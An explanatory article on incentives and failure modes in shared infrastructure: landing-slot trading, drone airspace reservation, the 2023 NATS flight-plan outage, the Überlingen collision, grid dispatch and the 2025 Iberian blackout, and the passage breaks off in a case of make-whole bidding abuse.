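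*Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) considers rules that find every trade of landing slots that would benefit some airlines without hurting others, and that never leave an airline worse off than it started. It shows that any such rule sometimes rewards an airline for deliberately delaying a flight, for misstating what delays cost it, or for withholding an empty slot. This is because two airlines may each have a slot that could compensate a third for making a trade possible. Each would prefer that the other give up its slot, and one can bring this about by hiding its own.

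One proposed alternative gives up some of these trades. Each slot has a fixed ranking of airlines, but its current owner has first claim. An airline keeps only the slots its flights would use, and each slot it turns down goes to the next airline in the ranking, which may then give up a later slot of its own. Once no more slots change hands, each airline arranges its flights as it likes. Under this rule, an airline never gains by postponing a cancellation, and each cancellation leaves every remaining flight with the same slot or an earlier one.

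Airlines can still benefit from deliberate delays under the alternative. This is consistent with the 2013 proof, in which an airline counts as better off only if none of its flights land later. A real airline might be willing to delay a small plane to land a full one sooner.

### How drones reserve airspace

A drone operator reserves a series of volumes, each a block of air for a stated period. The operator sends its plan to a service provider, a company that checks flight plans. Without involving a human controller, the provider looks up the other plans in a shared directory and accepts the new one if no volumes overlap.

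This check happens before take-off, and it helps avoid conflicts only with drones whose operators take part. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, by Evans, Egorov and colleagues, found in simulations that checking plans made flights considerably safer in both light and heavy traffic, but that the benefit depended on how many operators participated.

When several providers share airspace, priority can go to the operator whose check finishes first rather than the one who asked first, because a provider has to restart its check with the updated directory if somebody else files a plan in the meantime. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated two providers that had to replan 40 flights after an airspace closure. When all the requests came within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. That is nearly half of the 60 seconds a drone already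 in the air had to get a new plan before it had to declare a problem.

Connection speed also affected who got the airspace. At first, one provider's flight was always rejected, but its chances improved as Jessen slowed the other provider's connection. A provider could therefore gain an advantage by moving its computers closer to the directory, and an attacker could deprive a provider's customers of airspace by slowing that provider's network. LLM agents that compete for bookings on a first-come basis would have the same reason to invest in speed.

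### Why free booking rewards hoarding

In *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2022) point out that most proposals let operators reserve airspace for free and cancel at will, and that European rules would serve requests in order of arrival. They argue that once the sky gets crowded, a self-interested operator's best strategy is to reserve as much airspace as it can, as early as it can.

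Suppose a delivery company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will need a certain route at noon, and that the flight would earn it $10. If booking is free, reserving the route is worth $1 on average. The same is true of the route next to it and of the slot at 12:05. If the company waits until it knows what it needs, its rivals have time to book first. It therefore books all three without lying about its needs, and holds airspace that it will probably never use.

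First-come, first-served allocation can waste airspace even when no operator hoards it. A surveyor who could fly at any time of day may book noon a week ahead and block an urgent delivery. The surveyor would gladly move, but the system only approves or rejects each new request, without checking whether existing bookings could be rescheduled.

Airlines face similar temptations, but there are few of them and they deal with one another every day, so it is easy to reprimand one that misbehaves. Seuken and colleagues expect thousands of drone operators. An open agent economy would probably resemble the drone market more than the airline industry, and an LLM agent can also make and cancel bookings all day at almost no cost.

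European regulators plan to monitor operators and correct the rules if they see manipulation. Seuken and colleagues consider this approach flawed because manipulation can make the data look good. In some cities, for example, parents have learned to rank a school first only if it is likely to accept their child. The records then show that almost everyone gets the school they ranked first, though many wanted a different one.

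### What early filing is worth

Evans, Egorov and Munn of Airbus simulated two operators under a rule that gave priority to whoever filed a flight plan first. One operator filed its plans up to 30 minutes before departure, and the other filed at the moment it wanted to leave. If two plans conflicted, the flight filed later had to wait on the ground.

The table shows approximate average delays when each operator made 250 requests an hour and the first filed 30 minutes ahead.

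| Service | Early filer | Late filer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery from two warehouses | Just over 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 70% |
| Air taxis between seven landing sites | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 95% |

In light traffic, with 25 requests an hour from each operator, the difference was never more than 9 seconds. In moderate traffic, an operator that filed early enough had almost as little delay as it would have had with no competitor.

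To measure fairness, Evans and colleagues divided the geometric mean of the two operators' delay costs by the ordinary average. For two costs, P₁ and P₂, this gives

fairness = √(P₁ × P₂) / ((P₁ + P₂) / 2)

The fairness score is 1 when all operators bear equal costs and approaches 0 as one operator bears nearly all the cost. The cost formula gave extra weight to delays of more than five minutes, and with that weighting the busiest parcel scenario scored below 0.6. If cost is proportional to delay, the same scenario scores about 0.85, and the lightest traffic, where delays lasted only seconds, scores 0.35. The score therefore depends heavily on how long delays are weighted, which a regulator would have to decide first.

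The simulation shows how much an operator could gain by filing early, but not how operators would behave. The researchers set the filing times themselves, and neither operator booked flights it didn't need.

### Limits, auctions and deposits

The simplest remedy is to limit how early a booking can secure priority. Evans and colleagues found that with a limit of 250 seconds before departure, fairness stayed at 0.95 or above in every scenario. A company has little reason to hoard noon slots in the morning if its bookings get no priority until 11:56. But some operators, such as photographers planning a shoot, need certainty well in advance. The limit also doesn't settle which plan should get priority when two conflict before the deadline.

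Competing operators can share scarce airspace through an auction. *Combinatorial Auction-Based Strategic Deconfliction of Federated UTM Airspace*, by Leet and Morris of NASA and the University of Southern California, divides the sky into cells that each last three minutes. Operators bid on whole flight paths, since half a path is useless, and can list several alternatives but win at most one of them. The auction picks the most valuable set of bids that don't conflict. It then charges the winners under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, so each pays for the loss it imposes on other bidders, just as the drivers paid for the delay they caused.

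The design can also cap any one bidder's share of the airspace, for example at 5% of all cells. This limits hoarding only if a company can't register under several names. Operators can ask for the current price of a path, but the design restricts what they can learn, because a bidder who knows too much could bid just to raise a rival's price.

In simulated deliveries in Sendai, Japan, with up to 26,421 bids, computing the auction's winners always took less than two minutes. But the bids came from a formula, 100 yen minus the length of the path, so the simulation tested computing time and not whether operators would bid honestly.

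Airlines have resisted selling slots during bad weather. Schummer and Vohra list several reasons, including that small communities could lose flights and that airlines might hold slots to speculate on their price.

A refundable deposit would charge only for bookings that operators don't use. Suppose a flight is worth v, the operator needs it with probability p, and it loses a deposit d if it doesn't fly. Booking is worthwhile only if

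p × v > (1 − p) × d

If a flight is worth $10 and the deposit is $5, the operator should book only if its chance of flying is above one-third. The delivery company with a 10% chance would wait. Returning part of the deposit after an early cancellation would also encourage operators to release airspace while others can still use it. But like a fee for unused crossing slots, a deposit doesn't prevent breakdowns and may not deter a saboteur.

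### Use it or lose it

At the busiest airports, a coordinator allocates slots for regularly scheduled flights months in advance. A slot is the right to land or take off at a certain time. Airlines that already hold a slot get preference for it, but they have to use it often enough to keep it.

Requiring airlines to use a slot to keep it discourages them from leaving it empty, but it can also reward pointless flights. Suppose an airline must use a slot on 80 of 100 days to keep it for the next season, and it has already cancelled 20 times. If tomorrow's flight is nearly empty, cancelling it would save fuel but lose the slot. The airline is better off flying if the slot is worth more than the money the flight would lose. A deposit creates the same incentive whenever a pointless flight costs less than losing the deposit.

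An operator's use of airspace is weak evidence that it needs the airspace. Seuken and colleagues warn that a drone operator might take costly detours to fill airspace that a competitor wants, and say that airlines have behaved in similar ways. Software agents could block competitors even more cheaply, for instance by running trivial jobs to keep reserved computing time.

### Where the US drone rules stand

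The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which now need special permission. Badgi (2026) writes in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Part 146, which the FAA proposed alongside Part 108, would cover companies that provide data services such as checking flight plans for conflicts.

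Neither rule is final. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), as of 3 December 2026 the White House had been reviewing the final version of Part 108 since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December, 16 months after publishing the proposal.

One disputed provision would require pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this provision in January. A later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

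## What happens when air traffic automation receives bad data?

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan shut down automatic flight-plan processing at NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the United Kingdom. The plan followed international rules, and the flight, from Los Angeles to Paris, had operated before. But NATS's software derived an impossible route from the plan and could neither accept nor reject the result.

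Airlines flying through European airspace send their flight plans to Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts each plan to a standard format, adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and forwards it to the countries concerned. At NATS, a processor extracts the British part of the route and passes it to the National Airspace System, which supplies flight data to controllers.

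### Two places called DVL

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the error step by step. The processor correctly found the point where the plane would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it, so it discarded the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added.

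The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the plane would pass long before it reached Britain. The processor now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too. All this took about 20 seconds.

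Worldwide, more than 3,000 waypoints share a code with another, but a duplicate alone wouldn't have caused the failure. Among other conditions, the two waypoints had to lie on either side of UK airspace, and the true exit point had to be missing from the original plan. None of the more than 15 million plans the processor had handled since 2018 had this combination. NATS (2023) explained that the system couldn't reject the plan because the effect of doing so was unknown, and couldn't let it through because that might give controllers wrong information.

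### Why recovery took six hours

Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as flights changed routes, altitudes and times. Staff could manually enter about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 the processor handled in a typical busy hour. They prioritized updates for planes already in the air, and NATS restricted departures to keep traffic manageable.

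| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors stop |
| 08:59 | Engineers try to restart the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits UK traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:53 | A specialist, now on site, begins restarting the hardware |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the software supplier |
| 12:58 | The supplier has the bad plan isolated |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 |
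| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The restarts failed because a separate message switch kept each plan until the processor confirmed handling it. The processor shut down before it could confirm the bad plan, so the switch sent the plan again every time they reconnected, and the processor shut down again. Engineers had paused new messages, but according to NATS, they didn't know that the bad plan was waiting in a different queue. Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems, found the remedy within 20 minutes of the first call.

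The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. NATS checked its radar data and safety reports and found that the failure hadn't caused any safety incidents.

### A backup with the same flaw

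The two processors had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protects against a power cut or a broken disk, but not against an input the software can't handle, because both processors will respond to it the same way.

Suppose a main processor and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000. If every failure comes from a bad input that both receive, that chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as with no backup.

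NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the review panel that doing the same for flight plans would be expensive to develop and test, and neither NATS nor its supplier knew of another air traffic service that did so. The panel recommended that NATS review this policy and explain which systems use different backup software and which don't.

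In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS tested the processor's original 2018 software and found that it would have detected that the route made no sense, sent the plan to staff and continued with the next one. The supplier had rewritten the software in 2021 to support new airspace rules, and the new version lacked this check. NATS hadn't known that the check existed. A backup with the older logic would probably have kept working, although it would have needed its own updates for the new rules.

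### Setting one bad plan aside

The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside and continue with the rest. Handling that one plan would have used about a minute of the manual team's capacity.

NATS and its supplier gave several reasons for designing the software to shut down and alert an engineer. Later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing an earlier one can corrupt what follows. The error also stopped the software before it could complete the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. And the software couldn't distinguish one bad plan from hundreds, so shutting down seemed safest.

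Quarantine was still possible despite these difficulties, as the 2018 software shows. A system could hold back any amendments to the same flight until a person had dealt with the original message. It could also count the failures and shut down only when there were too many for staff to handle. Other message systems often set a message aside after a fixed number of failed attempts, but the NATS switch had no such function.

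The panel made 34 recommendations, including reviewing how NATS checks software, having skilled engineers on site at busy times, and keeping as much airspace capacity as possible when automation fails. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 are complete or part of continuing practice. The panel covered quarantining bad data in its findings but didn't make it a numbered recommendation, so the *Addendum*'s report doesn't confirm that the system can now do it. NATS fixed the specific error within three weeks, and the regulator said it would work with NATS to make sure the processor could survive unforeseen errors.

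### Failing safe or continuing with less

A system fails safe if it stops in a condition that can't cause harm, and it operates in a reduced mode if it keeps providing part of its service within safe limits. In 2023 the processors failed safe, while the air traffic service as a whole operated in a reduced mode, with manual entry and fewer flights. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated.

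Air traffic control needs a reduced mode because a plane in flight can't stop and wait. The departure limits didn't apply to planes already in the air or to flights from outside Europe and neighbouring regions, so controllers still had to handle those. Similarly, an intersection manager that stops granting requests still has to handle cars that are too close to brake in time.

According to NATS (2026), another failure began on 8 September 2026 when a previously unknown software defect corrupted data inside the National Airspace System. The link to the London control centre then dropped, as designed, to contain the problem. Controllers could still see planes on radar and talk to them, but they had to arrange handovers to neighbouring centres manually. NATS therefore cut traffic and handled 6,094 flights that day instead of about 8,000. Because arrivals outnumbered departures, airports filled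 up and some incoming planes had to divert.

ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026) reports that the transport secretary ordered an independent review. NATS says the failure was unrelated to the one in 2023 and that it has found no evidence of an attack.

A safe default can also cost the operator that chooses it too little to discourage unnecessary shutdowns. The 2023 failure cost airlines about £65 million, while NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets that year. The review panel wanted stronger incentives for NATS to keep the service running. NATS argued that large liabilities could discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed, because safety already has priority in NATS's licence and culture. A payment service that blocks transfers between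 LLM agents would raise the same question about incentives, since the agents' owners would bear most of the cost of an unnecessary shutdown.

### Checking an aircraft's reported position

Automation can check a flight plan for contradictions and compare a reported position with a physical measurement. Many aircraft calculate their position from satellite signals and broadcast it about once or twice a second. These broadcasts carry no digital signature, so an attacker on the ground can fake broadcasts from a plane that doesn't exist. A real plane can also broadcast the wrong position if it receives false satellite signals.

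Controllers can check a plane's broadcast position against radar, which measures the plane's direction and calculates its distance from the time a radio signal takes to travel there and back. If the radar shows nothing at the reported position, or shows the plane somewhere else, the controller has reason to distrust the broadcast.

Another method compares the times at which several ground receivers pick up the same broadcast. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so for receivers A and B

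distance to A − distance to B = speed of light × (arrival time at A − arrival time at B)

Suppose a plane reports a position 60 kilometres from receiver A and 30 kilometres from receiver B. Its signal should reach A 100 microseconds after B. If the gap is only 40 microseconds, the transmitter is just 12 kilometres farther from A than from B, so the reported position is false.

Two receivers can't catch every false report, because a signal sent from many different places would produce the same difference in arrival time. Four suitably placed receivers can usually calculate the transmitter's position in three dimensions. Their clocks must agree closely, since a one-microsecond error changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres. The method also needs several receivers within range, which makes it hard to use over oceans.

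In December 2025, India's civil aviation minister told parliament that some flights approaching Delhi had reported false satellite signals while using satellite-based landing procedures on one runway. Crews switched to contingency procedures, and traffic continued normally on runways with conventional ground-based aids. India keeps a minimum network of these aids for such cases, and unlike the second NATS processor, they don't depend on the input that failed.

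### A second layer on board

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, that works without the flight plan or the controller. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the time their replies take. It then estimates how soon the planes could meet:

time = distance / closing speed

Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 40 seconds. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, first warns the pilots about the other plane. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend. At cruising altitude, it gives this instruction about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two planes coordinate by radio so that one plane climbs and the other descends. If both systems select the same direction at once, the one with the higher identification number switches.

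TCAS doesn't need satellite positions to do this, but it does depend on equipment in other aircraft. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that answers its queries, and it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports.

### When the two layers disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone connection and a visual collision warning. Controllers in Germany saw the danger but couldn't get through by phone.

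The Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the passenger jet to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The controller didn't know this and repeated his instruction. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on both planes.

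Either layer would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS, the passenger jet would have climbed while the cargo plane descended. Under the controller's instructions, the cargo plane would have stayed level while the passenger jet passed below it. Having two layers made the outcome worse here because each crew followed a different one.

German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the decision by the passenger jet's crew to descend against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the international and company rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had already led to a near collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001.

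In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, and must tell the controller as soon as they can. The controller then stops giving the plane instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

Putting TCAS ahead of the controller makes sense because it updates about once a second, faster than the controller's radar, and coordinates both planes' movements. But the rule protects the planes only if both crews follow it, so a later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one plane moves the wrong way. Warnings that a plane is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over TCAS.

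## How does a power grid turn offers into binding instructions?

A grid operator's dispatch instructions bind power plants to the cheapest schedule that the transmission lines can handle. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the operator can't make latecomers wait as an intersection manager does. According to FERC's *2024 Energy Primer* (2024), a guide from the US energy regulator, the grid can store only a portion of the electricity customers need, so plants have to produce most of it at the moment of use.

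Electricity also spreads over all the lines between the plants and their customers rather than following a chosen path, so each plant's output affects how much the others can send. The operator therefore has to schedule all the plants together.

Alongside this system, the US has a process that is closer to a booking. Traders who want to move power between two points request transmission capacity. The utility tests the request on a model of the grid, then approves or denies it.

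### The dispatch problem

If lines had no limits, the operator could rank the offers by price and accept them from the cheapest upwards until they met the demand. Chatzivasileiadis (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)*, shows how to add the network. Suppose each place n on the grid has one plant, which offers power at a price of cₙ dollars per megawatt-hour. The operator chooses each plant's output, Pₙ, to

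minimise Σₙ cₙ × Pₙ

while meeting four conditions:

- Pₙ − Dₙ = Σₘ fₙₘ. Demand at n is Dₙ, and fₙₘ is the flow from n to a neighbouring place m. Whatever n produces beyond its own demand flows out over its lines.
- fₙₘ = (δₙ − δₘ) / xₙₘ. The angle δ describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each place, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. Together they determine how power divides among the lines.
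- −Fₙₘ ≤ fₙₘ ≤ Fₙₘ. No line carries more than its limit, F, in either direction.
- Lₙ ≤ Pₙ ≤ Uₙ. Each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.

The schedule must also work if the grid loses any single component, such as a line or a large plant. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion because a system with N components must stay secure with N − 1. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) sets out a version for line failures in which the operator repeats the network conditions for each possible outage. The flows can differ between cases, but the plants' outputs must be the same in all of them because nobody knows in advance which line will fail.

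### Two places, two prices

Suppose customers at B need 100 MW. A plant at A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour and a plant at B offers it at $50. Either could supply all 100 MW, but the connection from A to B can carry only 60 MW. The connection might consist of two 60 MW lines, with the operator keeping 60 MW of capacity free in case one line fails.

The cheapest schedule takes as much as possible from A, so A produces 60 MW and B produces 40 MW. This costs 60 × $20 + 40 × $50 = $3,200 an hour, compared with $2,000 if the connection had no limit. The operator also needs 60 MW of reserve at B in case the plant at A fails.

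The local price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at that place. As long as the connection is full, the lowest possible cost per hour is

20 × (60 + D_A) + 50 × (D_B − 60)

where D_A is the demand at A, currently zero, and D_B is the demand at B. An extra megawatt of demand adds $20 at A and $50 at B, so those are the two prices. The $30 difference is what one more megawatt of line capacity would save each hour. On a real grid, the price also includes the cost of energy lost in the lines.

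Plants receive the price where they deliver power, and customers pay the price where they take it (Savitski, 2019, *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies*). A plant at A that offered power at $15 would still receive $20. A small plant therefore has little reason to misstate its cost, because its offer mostly determines whether it runs, not what it earns. But a plant large enough to move the price can gain by overstating its cost.

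### Selling a day ahead and settling afterwards

Most US grid operators run two linked markets. In the day-ahead market, plants offer power for each hour of the next day, and accepted offers become financial commitments. In the real-time market, the operator updates the schedule every few minutes as demand changes and equipment fails. PJM, which runs the largest US market, updates prices and dispatch every five minutes for more than 12,000 locations, according to Hogan (2025).

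Settlement connects the two markets. For each hour, a plant receives

day-ahead price × amount sold + real-time price × (amount delivered − amount sold)

Suppose the plant at A sells 60 MW for one hour at $20 per megawatt-hour, but a pump fails and it delivers only 50 MW. By then the real-time price at A has risen to $80. The plant keeps its $1,200 from the day before and buys back the missing 10 megawatt-hours for $800. Falling one-sixth short therefore takes away two-thirds of its revenue and leaves it with $400.

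The rule doesn't force a plant to run when running is wasteful. If the real-time price falls to $10, the operator can tell the plant to shut down. The plant then buys back all 60 megawatt-hours for $600 and keeps the other $600 without burning any fuel. If it ran, it would keep the whole $1,200 but spend all of it on fuel, assuming its $20 offer matched its cost. Airlines, by contrast, have an incentive to fly nearly empty planes to keep their slots.

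A similar rule could work for computing time that an LLM agent has sold in advance, because a meter can record how much the agent delivered and other suppliers can make up any shortfall. It would work much less well for a promise to keep a secret.

The length of the settlement period also affects plants' incentive to respond quickly. Until March 2017, the New England operator calculated real-time prices every five minutes but paid plants the average for the hour. ISO New England's *ISO-NE market changes for subhourly settlements* explains that this gave some fast plants too little reason to respond quickly. Suppose the price is $50 for 55 minutes and $650 for the other five, so the hourly average is $100. A plant that produces one megawatt-hour during the spike, when the grid most needs it, would receive $100 under hourly settlement and $650 under five-minute settlement.

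### Penalties and tests

Settlement alone doesn't always give a plant a reason to follow its instruction. Suppose the plant at A produces 70 MW instead of the instructed 60. It receives $20 for each extra megawatt-hour, which equals its cost, so it neither gains nor loses. But the connection now carries 10 MW more than its safe limit. Grid operators therefore commonly charge plants that deviate from their instructions by more than a small tolerance.

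A plant that the operator pays to be on standby may not run for weeks, and in that time the operator can't tell from the meter whether it would have started if called. The operator has to order a test start or wait for an emergency to find out.

### When instructions don't arrive

Plants can respond to a shortage without receiving a message. The generators in conventional plants spin in step with one another, and when demand exceeds supply, they all slow down. This lowers the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz in Europe, across the whole grid. A device in each plant measures the frequency and adjusts the output:

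extra output = capacity × (drop in frequency / normal frequency) / droop

Droop, often set to 0.05, determines how strongly a plant responds to a change in frequency. If the frequency drops by 0.2%, from 50 to 49.9 hertz, a 500 MW plant with spare capacity adds 500 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 20 MW. Fifty such plants could replace the output of a lost 1,000 MW plant within seconds.

This response stops the frequency from falling further but doesn't bring it back to normal. To restore it, the operator calls on reserves, which are plants that have kept some capacity free or can start quickly. If the frequency still keeps falling, automatic switches cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. In continental Europe, this load shedding generally begins at 49 hertz.

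A car that gets no answer to its reservation request stays out of the intersection, but if every power plant stopped when it lost contact with the grid operator, a broken communication link could cause a blackout. A plant's safe default is to keep running and help correct the grid's frequency. It disconnects only when conditions could damage its equipment.

These layers work well when the problem is a shortage of power. On 28 April 2025, the problem in Spain was excessive voltage.

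### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 that day, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

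Grid operators control voltage through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so the equipment that absorbs or produces it has to be near the place where the voltage needs correcting.

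The dispatch equations above leave all of this out because they assume constant voltage. Chatzivasileiadis warns that operators must check the result with a fuller model and change the schedule if it breaks a voltage limit. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had ten conventional plants available for voltage control that day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, calls this the lowest number recorded in 2025.

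One reason was that a plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded the next morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025). The trade site Digital Substation reports that the grid met the N-1 criterion in that morning's calculations.

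### What the plants had to do, and what they did

| Plants | Obligation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large conventional plants | Match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time | Several matched it less often |
| Wind and solar plants | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | They absorbed less whenever their output fell, even if the voltage was rising |
| Plants on the 400 kV grid | Stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age | Some disconnected at lower voltages |

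A conventional plant that missed its target faced no economic consequence. Some plants may have had exemptions, and the panel doesn't assign liability. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some plants seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings instead of the full range the grid rules called for.

The 75% rule was also a weak test because a plant could miss the target for a quarter of the time and still comply, while the whole collapse took less than 90 seconds. Settlement prices each interval's energy, but voltage control had no similar price, so a plant lost no money by failing to provide it when it was most needed.

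Wind and solar plants contributed to the problem while following the rules. If a solar plant cuts its output from 100 MW to 50, for example, the fixed ratio means it also absorbs only half as much reactive power, which raises the voltage. Many of these plants could have adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, as plants in Portugal do, but Spanish rules didn't let them.

### How protective disconnections spread the failure

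In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports from Spain to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants begin to cut output by a total of about 500 MW |
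| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
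| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each disconnection protected the plant's own equipment but made the next disconnection more likely. A plant that left the grid stopped absorbing reactive power and sent less power over the lines, which both raised the voltage for the remaining plants. LLM agents could create a similar loop if they all withdrew from a market at the same price and each withdrawal pushed the price further.

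Some of the plants didn't need to disconnect when they did. When the transformer near Granada cut out, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV. EPRI explains that fast changes on that side can cause excessive voltage on the lower-voltage side, where many renewable plants connect. Elsewhere, the panel found protection settings below the required limits, and some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Small rooftop solar systems, which the operator couldn't see or control, also disconnected.

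Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, the level at which some plants could start to disconnect. Under the 420 kV limit common elsewhere in Europe, the margin would have been at least 15 kV.

Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further, because it lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout, because the cascade had already gone too far.

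The panel's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Some of that capacity already existed. When the voltage began to rise, Spain was using only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

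The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one component. It gave little protection here because many plants failed for a shared reason, and the first loss changed the voltage for all the others. The two NATS processors had a similar weakness, since one bad flight plan could stop both.

### Disputed blame and untested restarts

Red Eléctrica and the power companies blame each other. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a voltage-control service that makes providers fulfil their obligations. The companies' association replies that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few conventional plants and ignored earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because a larger margin could have come from more plants or from better performance by those already running.

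In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and Bialek wrote in August that the results weren't yet known. Missing records make it harder to assign responsibility. pv magazine reports that some companies told the panel they had no fault records, so the panel couldn't establish why certain plants disconnected.

Spain changed its rules in June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, and Red Eléctrica began authorising them to do so that October. The panel also recommended automatic reactors, checks on protection settings, and economic incentives for meeting obligations and penalties for missing them. These recommendations are voluntary.

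The blackout also showed that some standby plants didn't work as planned. Some plants have to start without outside power to restart a dead grid, but such attempts failed in several Spanish regions, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years. Spain's competition regulator warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

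## How have grid participants profited from false claims?

A meter records how much electricity a plant delivers, but grid operators also pay for things no meter can record, such as the electricity a factory would have used on a normal day. Several US companies have profited from this by submitting bids that looked cheaper than they were, overstating their cuts in demand, or offering cuts from customers who had never agreed to make them.

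### Bids that looked cheap

Starting a power plant is expensive, and the price of electricity may fall after the grid operator has committed to using the plant. Grid operators therefore use make-whole payments to protect plants from losses. If a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the operator pays the plant the $20 difference. The guarantee covers the plant's bid, whatever the plant costs to run.

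FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a J.P. Morgan trading unit made this guarantee its main source of profit. The unit controlled two old gas plants in Southern California that usually cost more to run than their power was worth. The plants lost money from January to August 2010, and in September the unit changed how it bid.

A gas plant can't run below a certain minimum output, and California's rules let the owner charge up to twice the estimated cost of producing that minimum. For one plant, the unit requested about $90 per megawatt-hour for the minimum output, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. For output above the minimum, it offered to pay the grid operator $30 per megawatt-hour to take the power.

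Suppose the minimum is 90 MW and the plant can produce another 135 MW. An hour at full output then appears to cost

90 × $90 − 135 × $30 = $4,050

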